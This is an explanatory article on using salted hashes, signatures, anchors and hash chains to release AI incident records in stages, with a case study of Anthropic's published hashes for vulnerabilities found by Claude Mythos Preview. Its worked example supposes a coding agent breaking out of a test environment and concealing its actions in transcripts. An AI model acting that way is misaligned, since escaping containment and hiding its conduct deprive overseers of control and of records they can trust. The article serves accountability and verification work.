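# Cryptographic commitments for releasing AI incident records in stages

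## Commitments, hashes and what an incident record is

A cryptographic commitment is a short value that fixes the content of a document without revealing it. The document's holder publishes the value first and the document later, and anybody can then recompute the value from the document to check that they match. The idea is older than computers. Robert Hooke discovered his law of elasticity in 1660 but did not want to publish it yet, so he published an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*. He later gave the solution, *ut tensio sic vis* ("as is the extension, so is the force"). The anagram let him claim priority without revealing the law, but it was a weak commitment by modern standards, because a patient author might have rearranged the letters into a different Latin sentence and claimed that one.

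An AI developer can face much the same problem after a safety incident. It holds an incident record, a document or log of what happened, which may include transcripts of the model's actions, a timeline, findings and perhaps a finished report. The developer may have good reasons not to publish the record yet. It may describe an unpatched software flaw, contain users' personal data, or bear on an open investigation. But until the record is published, the developer controls every copy. Without some earlier public trace, readers who ask whether the published text is the one that existed at the time will have only the developer's word.

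European law already requires some incident reports in stages. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a working paper on evidence from AI agents, describes the deadlines. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, an organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours and, generally, a final report within a month. The EU AI Act generally sets a limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems. A developer under such rules writes several accounts of one event in a few weeks, and someone reading the last may well want to know what the first contained.

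The publisher, usually the developer, holds the records and decides what to commit to and what to release. The verifier is anyone who checks a released record against an earlier commitment.

### Hash functions

The cryptographic hash function, which replaces Hooke's anagram, turns a message of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is one line or a ten-gigabyte log. The same input always produces the same digest, but changing one comma produces a digest that looks unrelated. Dang's *Secure Hash Standard*, the US federal specification of SHA-256 and related functions, states that digests are used to detect whether a message has changed since the digest was generated.

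The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects any hash function it approves to have three properties, which its *Hash Functions* page defines. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask who would attack each one.

- **Preimage resistance**: given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. The attacker here is a curious reader who tries to work backwards from a published hash.
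- **Second-preimage resistance**: given one particular input, nobody can feasibly find another with the same digest. The attacker is a publisher who committed to an honest record and now regrets it.
- **Collision resistance**: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest. The attacker is a publisher who plans ahead, builds a frank record and a mild one with the same hash, publishes the hash, and decides later which record to show.

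Collision resistance is the hardest of these to provide, because the attacker can choose both inputs. It also matters most for commitments to incident records, because the publisher writes the record and so could choose both inputs.

NIST expresses strength in bits, where *n* bits means the best attack takes roughly 2ⁿ operations. SHA-256 has 256 bits of preimage resistance but only 128 bits of collision resistance, because any two digests in a collection can collide and the number of pairs grows with the square of the collection's size. Second-preimage resistance is 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the message, so a one-megabyte record, with about 2¹⁴ blocks, has 242 bits. Attacks at all of these strengths are out of reach. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card,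 computes about 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. At that rate, 2¹²⁸ hashes take about 4 × 10²⁰ years.

Hash functions can become less secure over time, however. SHA-1, once standard, now has less than 80 bits of collision resistance. NIST deprecated it in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. A publisher who expects to open a commitment years from now should allow for this. Brömme uses SHA-512 for long-lived records as a conservative choice, but does not claim that SHA-256 is unsuitable today.

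A hash depends only on a file's exact bytes. If a publisher exports the same log twice, with the fields in a different order or the timestamps in another format, the two files have different digests even though no fact has changed, so an honest publisher can fail its own check. Brömme therefore treats the step before hashing as part of the scheme's security. The publisher needs written rules for field order, character encoding, timestamps, metadata, redactions and attachments. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), a prototype for offline checking of evidence from communicating AI agents, implements such rules. It writes every record as JSON with sorted keys and no optional spacing, and it rejects non-finite numbers. It puts each record in an envelope with the format version, the name of the list the record belongs to, and the record's type, identifier and complete content. It then derives one value,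 the incident root, from all the envelopes in a fixed order.

### From a hash to a commitment

Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, describe a commitment scheme as a locked box. The sender hands over the box in the commit phase and the key in a later phase. With a hash function and an incident record, the procedure runs as follows.

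1. The publisher fixes the exact bytes of the record.
2. It draws a salt, a random value of 32 bytes, and keeps it secret.
3. It computes c = H(salt ‖ record), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end.
4. It publishes c, which is the commitment, and stores the salt and the record.
5. To open the commitment, it releases the record and the salt.
6. The verifier computes H(salt ‖ record) and compares the result with c.

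The published rules have to specify the salt's length. Otherwise, the publisher could open the commitment with a longer "salt" that includes the first paragraph of the record. The joined string would be the same, so the hash would still match, but the released record would be missing its first paragraph.

Deployable designs differ slightly from this formula. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) commit to each item of a private dataset as SHA-256(tag ‖ salt ‖ item hash). They hash the file first, so that anyone can reproduce the item hash with standard tools, then hash that value together with a fixed tag and a 32-byte salt.

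A commitment must be *binding*, meaning the publisher cannot open it to a different value, and *hiding*, meaning it reveals nothing about the content before the publisher opens it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) briefly states both properties for an AI developer that commits to facts about a model now and opens them to a regulator later.

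Binding follows from collision resistance. If a publisher could open c to two different records, it would have two different strings, each a salt followed by a record, with the same hash, which is a collision. Collisions exist because there are far more possible records than 256-bit digests, but collision resistance means that nobody can find one.

Hiding requires more than collision resistance. Halevi and Micali point out that a collision-resistant function can still leak part of its input. For example, suppose we take a good hash function and append the last hundred bits of the input to every digest. Collisions are no easier to find, but anyone can read the end of the record from the commitment, even if the record is salted. Karamuk and colleagues therefore state a separate assumption for hiding. They model salted SHA-256 as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a fresh random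 value for every new input, and they require salts that stay secret and unpredictable.

Halevi and Micali's scheme avoids such an assumption. The sender first hashes the message to a short string s, then picks a random string x, longer than s, and a function h from a simple, well-understood family such that h(x) = s. The commitment consists of the hash of x and a description of h. Even a receiver with unlimited computing power gains only an exponentially small advantage in guessing the message, and the proof assumes only that the hash function is collision-resistant. The scheme requires only two hashes and one extra function that is quick to compute. A plain salted hash is probably good enough for incident records, since a verifier can check it with one command, but its secrecy depends on an assumption about SHA-256 that its binding does not need.

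### Why the salt matters

Publishing H(record) without a salt would still be binding, but anyone who can guess the record could confirm the guess. Incident records are often easier to guess than they look.

A short incident form might have four fields: the date (one of 365), severity (one of 5), model (one of 10) and incident type (one of 20). There are 365 × 5 × 10 × 20 = 365,000 ways to fill it in. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in 0.365 milliseconds, and the form whose hash matches the published value is the record. The graphics card in the test that Tom's Hardware reported would take about 13 microseconds.

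Companies have made this mistake with personal data. Ed Felten explained it in a 2012 post for the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, titled *Does Hashing Make Data 'Anonymous'?* There are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so a laptop could hash all of them in less time than it takes to get a coffee. An analyst could also compute the hashes in advance and keep an index for looking up the number behind each one. In 2024, FTC staff put the time needed to hash them all at seconds. They also cited the agency's complaint against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent Facebook hashed email addresses. The complaint alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook thus learned who was seeking counselling.

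Free prose is much harder to guess than a form, because nobody can list every possible forty-page report. But a journalist with a leaked draft that lacks only one employee's name could find the name by computing at most one hash per employee.

A secret 32-byte salt makes this kind of search impractical, because the guesser would have to try 2²⁵⁶ possible salts, about 10⁷⁷, with each of the 365,000 forms. An index prepared in advance is useless for the same reason. Password systems store the salt beside the hash, so an intruder who steals one gets both, but the salt in a commitment has to stay secret until the opening. It also has to be new for each record, because a publisher that reused one salt would expose all its other short records to guessing as soon as it opened the first.

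### Who committed, and by when

A hash alone doesn't identify its publisher, because anyone can post one or copy someone else's. The publisher therefore adds a digital signature to the commitment with a private key, and verifiers check the signature with the matching public key. The usual security requirement, as Balan and colleagues give it, is that an attacker who has seen many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. *A2A-ForensicTrace* signs the incident root together with the incident's identifier, which keeps a publisher from presenting the evidence of one incident as that of another. The signature identifies only a key, though, and Karamuk and colleagues note that keys are trivial to create, so some outside arrangement has to tie the key to an accountable organisation.

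A dated public posting of c shows that the record existed in its exact form by that date. As Brömme points out, it does not show when the record was created. A publisher that posts c on 3 March might have written the record in January and revised it every week until it committed. To establish an earliest date for its signature as well, the publisher can include an unpredictable value in what it signs. Karamuk and colleagues suggest, as future work, using the output of a public randomness beacon, a network that emits a fresh random value every few seconds. The signature must be later than that output, although the text of the record may be older.

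The publisher has to post the commitment somewhere it cannot quietly alter it. If a developer posts a hash on its own website, readers have to trust the developer not to change it. A commitment placed beyond the publisher's later control is an *anchor*, and it can be placed in a newspaper, a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Brömme observes that a log run by the organisation whose conduct is in question may show signs of tampering but still requires readers to trust that organisation.

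Binding prevents a publisher from opening one commitment in two ways, but it does not stop the publisher from making two commitments, even if each is signed and dated. A developer could commit to one report that blames the model and another that blames a contractor, then later open whichever suits it. Karamuk and colleagues address a similar trick in audits, where a data holder registers many commitments and shows only the one with the best result. Their remedy is to fix the commitment's name in advance. Independent servers accept only one commitment per name, and an auditor demands a receipt from every server on a list chosen beforehand. One honest server on that list is enough to stop a second commitment under the same name. A publisher that can invent new names or keys at will can evade this rule, so someone else has to choose the name for each incident.

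### Authenticity is not truth

A commitment to a false record still opens correctly. If the publisher writes on day one that the model never left its test environment, when in fact it did, the salt, hash, signature and date will all pass verification a year later. The verifier can confirm only that this was the publisher's account on day one.

A record can be false even if the people who sign it are honest. Brömme describes a compromised logging system that suppresses the messages agents sent each other and anchors a harmless substitute. Every later step then works correctly, but on the wrong input. Signed event records, hardware-protected keys and independent monitoring of the logging system make this harder. These measures control how an organisation captures its evidence, and hashing cannot replace them.

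In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied schemes in which a company commits to a secret model and proves to an auditor that the model passes a test. They forged training data so that a model passed with over 99% accuracy on the audit dataset but scored less than 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution, even though the commitment and the proof were both sound. Of the nine published schemes they examined, six were at least partly open to such attacks. The analogy with incident records is loose, since a model is not a report, but in both cases the cryptography guarantees something about the committed object and readers are tempted to infer something about the world.

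### Five questions for any scheme

Truth, then, is not among the things a commitment scheme can be asked to prove. There are five narrower questions to put to each scheme:

1. Is the record unchanged?
2. Who committed to it?
3. By when?
4. In what order did the records come?
5. Is anything missing?

A salted hash shows whether a record has changed since the publisher committed to it, a signature shows who signed it (given a known key), and an anchor shows that the commitment existed by a certain time. Separate commitments are poor evidence of the order of events. If a publisher anchors several records within minutes of each other, the order in which they appear may reflect network delays or batching more than the order of events, as Brömme warns for blockchains. The usual fix is to number the records and include in each one the hash of the record before it, which makes a hash chain.

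The fifth question is the hardest, and often the one that readers of an incident report care about most. Integrity means that what the publisher committed to is unchanged, while completeness means that the publisher recorded everything it should have. Karamuk and colleagues state that their guarantees concern the committed set, and that an outside procedure has to establish whether that set is the right one. If the publisher never recorded an event, or never committed to it, a verifier has no hash to check.

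## Anthropic's published hashes of unpatched vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The company decided not to release it publicly. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), it gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. Everyone else had to judge the model from what Anthropic published.

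Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Over 99% of all the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, and publishing details would have helped attackers. So for the unpatched flaws they mentioned, they published SHA-3 hashes of documents that Anthropic held. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once the disclosure process for that flaw was complete, and no later than 90 plus 45 days after Anthropic reported the flaw to the affected party.

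These vulnerability records describe flaws in other people's software, whereas an incident record describes something that went wrong with the developer's own system. The method also suits incident records because in both cases the developer has a document that it has good reason to withhold for some months.

But the comparison makes the method look better suited to incident records than it is, for two reasons. A reader can test an opened vulnerability record by running the exploit against the affected version of the software, but nobody can rerun an incident. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to open these commitments because each document would show its model doing something impressive, while a developer that has committed to an embarrassing incident record has an incentive to keep it closed.

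### The fifteen hashes

The appendix to the post lists fifteen hashes, sorted by subject. Some are hashes of reports, which describe a flaw, and the rest are of proofs of concept, which demonstrate one, usually with code.

| Subject | Reports | Proofs of concept |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit chains on web browsers | 0 | 2 |
| Virtual machine monitor | 0 | 1 |
| Local privilege escalation | 3 | 3 |
| Smartphone lock screen bypass | 0 | 1 |
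| Remote denial of service against an operating system | 0 | 1 |
| Cryptography libraries | 3 | 0 |
| Linux kernel logic bug | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

The documents on privilege escalations, which let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, seem to come in pairs, each with a report and a proof of concept. If so, the fifteen documents cover about twelve flaws or exploit chains.

Carlini and colleagues used SHA3-224, which belongs to a newer hash family than SHA-256, and they mention no salt. If they used none, that is probably harmless for a long exploit, which nobody could guess. It would also let a software vendor who received the identical file confirm the match without waiting for Anthropic to reveal anything.

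Anthropic says it relies on preimage resistance and that "for similar reasons" it could not later reveal a different document with the same hash. The second claim needs collision resistance, since Anthropic wrote the documents itself. Finding a collision for a 224-bit hash would take about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, operations, so the conclusion still holds.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Readers can rule out empty files, because the SHA3-224 hash of an empty file always begins 6b4e0342 and none of the fifteen published hashes does. It is harder to rule out that the files contain nonsense.

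### Checking one of them

A virtual machine monitor is the software that lets a cloud provider run many customers' systems on one computer while keeping them apart. Carlini and colleagues reported a flaw in one that lets a malicious customer system, the guest, write into the memory of the host. They did not name the product, and they committed to this value:

b63304b28375c023abaa305e68f19f3f8ee14516dd463a72a2e30853

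It has 56 hexadecimal digits of four bits each, which makes 224 bits. A reader would check an opening like this:

1. Find a copy of the post that somebody saved before the opening. Anthropic promised to replace the hash with a link, so the current page may no longer print it.
2. Download the released file and leave it exactly as it is. Opening it in an editor and saving it again could change the bytes.
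3. Compute its hash, for example with the command `openssl dgst -sha3-224` followed by the file's name.
4. Compare all 56 digits.
5. Read the file, or run it on an unpatched copy of the product, and see whether it produces the out-of-bounds write that the post described.

The last step is easy to forget, but it is needed because the label "virtual machine monitor" appears beside the hash and was not itself hashed. An unrelated document with the right digest would pass the first four steps.

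The saved copy also matters because the hashes are on Anthropic's own website, where the company can change them. It edited the post two days after publication to correct the list of authors, though there is no sign that it changed the hashes. The evidence that the hashes date from April is therefore the copies that other people made that month.

The product is probably Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write that a guest with root privileges could trigger, and Amazon submitted the entry on the day of Anthropic's post. Anthropic has not confirmed the match, and the hash alone cannot show whether it is correct.

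### Whether Anthropic has opened them

The post still printed all fifteen hashes on 17 July 2026. This is good evidence that Anthropic had opened none of them by then, but it is not conclusive, because Anthropic could have turned a hash into a link without changing its digits. It is not established whether Anthropic has opened any since.

The deadlines are also uncertain. The 135 days start when Anthropic contacts the vendor, and the post doesn't give that date for any of the fifteen. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April, the period ended on 20 August. Some periods may have started later, because Carlini and colleagues said that they were still "in various stages" of reporting flaws to FreeBSD, an operating system.

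Two of the flaws can be dated if their likely matches are correct. The post mentions a report and a proof of concept for an unnamed FreeBSD flaw, and its appendix lists both under privilege escalation. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026), a later page, covers a FreeBSD privilege escalation that the company reported to the maintainers on 18 March. Counting from that date, the limit was 31 July. The post also mentions a certificate bypass in a cryptography library that had become public "this morning". That fits a flaw in the Botan library, where a function accepted any certificate whose name matched a stored one without checking that the two were the same. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) gives 7 April as the publication date. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) says the flaw was reported to the maintainers on 27 March, which makes the limit 9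 August.

By 2 November the limit had passed for every flaw that Anthropic reported on or before 20 June, which probably includes most of the fifteen. But a reader with only the April post could not tell whether any particular hash was overdue. Only the publisher can calculate a deadline that runs from a private event, and the deadline never comes if the event never happens. A publisher can avoid both problems by printing a calendar date beside each commitment.

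### The ledger that followed

In May Anthropic started a much larger list. Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list about it on 23 May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. At that time Anthropic counted 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities across 281 open-source projects. By 2 November its list had 7,349 hashes, and it counted 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026).

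The ledger does not open the April hashes. Its entries are SHA-3-512 digests of newly structured documents, so hashing a released file will not reproduce an April hash, even if both cover the same flaw, as they may for Firecracker, FreeBSD and Botan. The ledger also covers only open-source software, so it leaves out at least the two April hashes for closed-source products.

It is better specified than the April list, however. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the input to each hash as a JSON document with sorted keys and no extra whitespace, containing the finding's identifier, project, title, description, severity ratings and several other fields. The fields don't include a salt, though the identifier and a creation time recorded to the second make guessing harder. Anyone can download the document for an opened entry and recompute its hash.

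Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) is an opened entry about a low-severity flaw in OpenSC, a library for smart cards. Anthropic's partner sent the report on 3 March, the project had a patch by 29 March, and Anthropic opened the commitment on 17 August, 167 days after the report. The document contains only a title and a one-sentence description. Its fields for technical details, reproduction steps and the proof of concept are empty, so although the commitment was binding, it covered very little.

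The ledger's commitment dates also need care because they come from Anthropic's own records and, as Anthropic says, can be earlier than the date on which it computed or first listed the hash. The FreeBSD entry has a commitment date of 19 March, but the hashed document contains a creation time of 14 May. Anthropic therefore almost certainly computed the hash on or after 14 May, more than three weeks after the patch was released. The Botan entry has a similar gap, from 28 March to 14 May. A verifier can rely only on the date when outsiders first saw a hash. The April post is stronger on this point because anyone could copy its hashes on the day it was published.

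The ledger also has looser deadlines than the April post. They are set by Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found its terms contradictory. Under one passage, Anthropic must publish details after 90 days or when a patch is released, whichever comes first, but under another it generally waits 45 days after a patch. The policy also allows extensions and exceptions. Nearly three weeks after the launch, Garrity counted 27 opened findings and ten more that had passed 90 days unopened. He could make that count only because the unopened entries were public, which is a benefit of publishing commitments even when the publisher is late.

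### Choosing what to commit

Anthropic could have published the same fifteen hashes whether it had found only twelve serious flaws by 7 April or five thousand. A reader can't tell from the hashes which is true, and still couldn't if Anthropic opened every one and every exploit worked.

Carlini and colleagues committed to the documents behind the examples in their post, and authors pick examples because they are good ones. They argue separately for "thousands" of vulnerabilities, extrapolating to the unchecked findings from 198 of the model's reports that professional reviewers had checked. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those reports. However, Carlini and colleagues also write that they send the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample, and the rate among the rest could be different.

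Anthropic could have used commitments to support the larger claim by committing to the full list of findings, with one hash per finding, and then letting a public random value determine which ones an outside reviewer would examine in confidence. Karamuk and colleagues designed this kind of draw for private datasets. If a reviewer drew 198 findings at random from several thousand and confirmed the rating in 89% of them, the rate for the whole list would very likely lie between 85% and 93%. Anthropic could not have biased the draw towards its best work, because it would have fixed the list before anyone knew the random value.

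Critics complained about this gap. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that the model's 244-page system card, in which Anthropic reports its tests, has no count of previously unknown vulnerabilities. It also lacks a list of CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws), a severity breakdown, a false-positive rate and a disclosure timeline. Garrity found it odd that the announcement claimed thousands of flaws while the research named only one CVE.

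The hashes answer a small part of the criticism. Without them, if Anthropic published an exploit in August, after the vendor's own advisory, a sceptic could fairly ask whether Anthropic had the exploit in April. Opening a hash would settle that, but it would not show that Mythos Preview, rather than a human researcher, wrote the exploit. It also would not provide a count or an error rate, which were the critics' main demands.

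Better evidence came later. FreeBSD's record of the fix (markj, 2026) credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic with the report, which is an outside party's confirmation that the flaw was real. By November, Anthropic was publishing ratings from the external firms, which had rated 1,411 of 1,868 findings high or critical. Those figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard and cover several models over a longer period, but they make the April claim much easier to believe than the fifteen hashes did.

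The selection problem is worse for incident records because no vendor or maintainer holds a copy of them, as one usually does for a software flaw. A developer with forty incidents in a year could commit to the twelve in which its monitoring worked well and open all of them on time. Every check would pass, but the other twenty-eight might contradict the impression readers got of its safety.

### Parallel commitments

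A publisher can also cheat by committing to every possible prediction. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A publisher can hash each set with its own salt and post the hashes under different names. Once the answers are known, it reveals the one correct set. The hash matches and the date is correct, and nobody knows that the other 1,023 hashes came from the same publisher, so the file looks like a forecast that had one chance in 1,024 of being right by luck.

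In incident reporting, the likely use of multiple commitments is to fake an early diagnosis. A developer that doesn't know the cause can commit to a separate report for each plausible cause on the first day, reveal the correct report when the investigation ends six weeks later, and claim that it understood the problem within a day.

Binding stops a publisher from hedging within a single document, because opening the commitment reveals the whole text, including any wrong guesses. Readers can detect hedging across several documents only if they require the publisher to put all its commitments on one list, close the list by a set date, and open every item on it. Without the list, the publisher could leave its wrong guesses unmentioned, and a list alone would let it leave them unopened. Readers must also reject any opening whose hash was not on the list, even if it verifies.

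Anthropic's April post comes close to this standard. It lists all fifteen hashes in one appendix under the company's name, with a subject beside each, and the promise covers all of them. If Anthropic did not open one of the hashes, the omission would be easy to notice, at least for someone who knew the hash's deadline.

The ledger is looser because Anthropic can mark an entry as withdrawn, though it never removes the hash. It might do so because the finding duplicated a known issue, or because an edit to the details produced a new hash and a new entry. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, readers see only the old hash and its date. For software flaws this is probably just routine record-keeping. Applied to incident records, the same rule would let a developer commit to a frank report, withdraw it, and commit to a milder one a week later without showing readers the first version.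 A ledger of incidents would need a rule requiring developers to open withdrawn versions along with the final one.

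## Hash chains built in advance and released record by record

Anthropic committed to each vulnerability document separately. To release an incident file in parts, a developer that has finished its investigation can instead link the records so that one published hash fixes their contents and order. Each release then includes the value readers need to check the next one.

Gennaro and Rohatgi, two cryptographers at IBM, devised the method in 1997 for digital streams such as films. Someone who watches a film as it downloads cannot wait for the last frame before checking the sender's signature, and signing every block separately would have been slow. For a stream that the sender has in full beforehand, their patent, *How to sign digital streams*, describes a cheaper way:

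1. The sender divides the stream into blocks.
2. It hashes the last block and attaches the hash to the block before it.
3. It hashes that block, including the attached hash, and attaches the result to the block before that. It continues in this way back to the first block.
4. It signs the hash of the first block, then sends the signature and the blocks in order.

The recipient checks one signature at the start. Each block contains the hash of the next, so the recipient can then check every new block by computing a single hash.

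Gennaro and Rohatgi considered it only a mild restriction that the sender must know the whole stream in advance, since senders of films, recorded sound and small programs already do. The restriction is more serious for incident records. A developer can use the method only once the file is complete, so committing to records during an investigation requires a chain that grows with events. Speed hardly matters for a handful of records released over several months. The benefit is that the developer cannot change a later record after publishing an earlier one.

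### Four records and one signed hash

Suppose a developer's coding agent breaks out of a test environment in October. The developer finishes investigating in December and plans to release four records the following year.

| Record | Content | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary of the incident | 1 February |
| 2 | Timeline | 1 April |
| 3 | Transcripts of the agent's actions | 1 June |
| 4 | Findings on the cause | 1 August |

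The developer draws a secret 32-byte salt for each record and computes an ordinary salted commitment to it, cᵢ = H(saltᵢ ‖ recordᵢ). It then builds the chain from the end:

- h₄ = H(c₄ ‖ END)
- h₃ = H(c₃ ‖ h₄)
- h₂ = H(c₂ ‖ h₃)
- h₁ = H(c₁ ‖ h₂)

END is a fixed 32-byte string, such as all zeros. Nobody knows an input whose SHA-256 hash is all zeros, so the developer could not later invent a fifth link that hashes to END.

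On 10 January the developer signs and anchors a statement. It contains the number of records, their titles and release dates, the rules for computing the hashes, and h₁. The developer keeps the records, the salts and the other hashes to itself. Readers learn nothing about the content of the records from h₁, because every record has its own secret salt.

If the developer changes one comma in record 4, c₄ changes, and so do h₄, h₃, h₂ and h₁. The developer therefore has to settle the wording of its findings before it publishes anything, although readers won't see them until August. This is inconvenient, but it is the main reason to use the scheme. If readers of the timeline in April point out a failure the developer had hoped nobody would notice, it can't quietly revise the findings in response. It can publish a correction, but readers will be able to compare it with the original.

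### Checking the releases

On 1 February the developer releases record 1, salt₁ and h₂. A verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Check the signature on the January statement and take h₁ from it.
2. Compute c₁ = H(salt₁ ‖ record 1).
3. Compute H(c₁ ‖ h₂) and compare the result with h₁.

If the values match, the verifier can trust both record 1 and h₂, because a publisher would have to find a collision to supply a different h₂ that also led to h₁. The verifier stores h₂ for the next release.

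On 1 April the developer releases record 2, salt₂ and h₃. The verifier computes c₂ = H(salt₂ ‖ record 2), then H(c₂ ‖ h₃), and compares the result with the stored h₂. The developer does not need to sign this release, because the January signature on h₁ already covers it. The verifier stores h₃ to check the transcripts when they are released.

The check works no matter who supplies the record. If an employee leaked record 3 in May with its salt and h₄, a journalist could confirm it was genuine by checking it against h₃, which has been public since April.

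Suppose that in May the developer deletes an exchange from the transcripts in which the agent concealed what it was doing. On 1 June it releases the edited version, record 3\*, with salt₃ and h₄. The verifier computes c₃\* = H(salt₃ ‖ record 3\*), which differs from c₃. As a result, H(c₃\* ‖ h₄) differs from h₃, so the verifier rejects the release.

The developer supplies the salt and h₄, so it could also try to adjust those until the hashes matched. It would have to find either another salt and record that hash to c₃ or another pair of 32-byte values that hash to h₃. Second-preimage resistance makes both infeasible, and collision resistance does the same for a deception that the developer planned before January.

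A check can fail because the developer falsified the transcripts, exported them with different line endings, or copied the wrong salt. The verifier has never seen c₃ and cannot tell these cases apart. It also cannot rely on the h₄ that came with the failed release, so it cannot yet check record 4.

### Skipping a record

A developer may have good reason to withhold one record permanently or much longer than planned. Suppose a court forbids it in May to publish the transcripts because they contain a customer's data. On 1 June it releases only c₃ and h₄, 64 bytes in total. The verifier computes H(c₃ ‖ h₄), finds that it equals h₃, and stores h₄.

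On 1 August the developer releases record 4 and salt₄. The verifier computes c₄ and then H(c₄ ‖ END), which equals h₄. Readers now have three verified records and can see that record 3 is missing. They can also see that the developer wrote its findings before January and did not adapt them to the court's decision.

The developer also remains bound to the transcripts. If the court lifts its order two years later, the developer can release record 3 and salt₃, and anyone can compare their hash with c₃. Until then, the salt prevents readers from testing guesses about the record. Readers also cannot be sure that a record exists, because the developer could have used 32 random bytes as c₃. How much they can fairly infer from such a gap depends on the publisher's obligations and reasons.

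The original stream method has no separate commitments to the blocks, and a developer that copied it directly would hash the raw records:

- g₄ = H(record 4 ‖ END)
- g₃ = H(record 3 ‖ g₄)
- g₂ = H(record 2 ‖ g₃)
- g₁ = H(record 1 ‖ g₂)

This chain works just as well if the developer releases everything, but the developer cannot skip a record. After the April release, the verifier has g₃. The verifier can confirm g₄ only by hashing it together with record 3 and checking that the result is g₃, which requires every byte of record 3. If the developer publishes g₄ alone, the verifier cannot connect it to the signed hash, and so cannot check record 4 while record 3 is secret.

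*Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) describes the same weakness in broadcasting. If a sender simply spreads one signature over many packets, the receiver needs all of them to verify it. The paper addresses accidental packet loss, whereas a gap in an incident file is usually deliberate.

The version with separate commitments seems better for incident records than the raw chain, because it lets an honest publisher withhold one record without casting doubt on the rest. The raw chain arguably gives a developer a stronger incentive to release everything, since a developer that withholds the transcripts also loses the ability to prove that its findings are original. But much of the harm would fall on readers. A developer under a court order to withhold the transcripts could not prove anything about its findings even if it wanted to,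 and a developer that preferred to keep its findings vague could use the transcripts as an excuse.

The raw chain also protects the last record less well. In g₃, the secret value g₄ acts as a salt, because nobody can guess g₄ while record 4 is secret and hard to guess. Record 4 is hashed with only the public string END, so once the developer has released g₄ with record 3, anyone who can guess record 4 can confirm the guess two months early.

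### Stopping early

A developer can also stop releasing records. Suppose it releases records 1 and 2 on time and then nothing more. How much readers know on 1 September depends on what the developer signed in January.

| Signed in January | What readers know on 1 September |
|---|---|
| h₁ only | The chain has at least one more link |
| h₁ and the number of records | Records 3 and 4 are missing |
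| h₁, the number of records and the schedule | Record 3 is three months late and record 4 is one month late |

Even without a count, the developer can't present record 2 as the end of the file. The verifier needed h₃ to check record 2, and h₃ is not END. To end the chain there, the developer would have to find a collision that makes H(c₂ ‖ END) equal h₂. This is an advantage over chains that grow with events, where a publisher can more easily leave off the latest entries. But a reader who sees h₃ can't tell how many records follow. If the developer had stopped before the first release, a reader with only h₁ would not even know whether there was a second record.

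Publishing the count removes this uncertainty and takes the developer almost no effort. A false count is risky because it conflicts with the chain. If the developer claims three records when it has built a chain of four, readers will find h₄ in the third release where END should be. If it claims five, END will appear one release early. But readers will see the conflict only if the releases get that far, so they should treat the count as a signed claim until they reach the end of the chain.

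Some developers may worry about revealing the number of records, since a file with thirty suggests a more serious incident than a file with two. A developer could hide the number by adding blank records until every file had, for example, ten, but this would weaken the protection against stopping early. If the developer stopped after record 2, it could claim that the other eight were blank, and readers could not prove otherwise until the developer opened them.

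The count also gives every record equal weight. A developer that put everything damaging into record 4 could release the first three and truthfully claim it had released three quarters of the file. Listing each record's title and length in the January statement would make this harder, because readers would know that the unreleased record was the 60-page report on the cause. The developer should repeat each title inside the record so that the salted hash covers it.

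The schedule needs calendar dates, which Anthropic's April post lacked, and a rule for changing them. Perrig and colleagues warn broadcasters never to use the broadcast itself to announce a new schedule for disclosing keys, because a receiver that missed the announcement would keep relying on the old one. In an incident chain, the developer fixes the content of every record before the first release, so it cannot use record 2 to announce a delay it decides on later. It has to sign and anchor that notice separately, and readers should keep the original dates for comparison.

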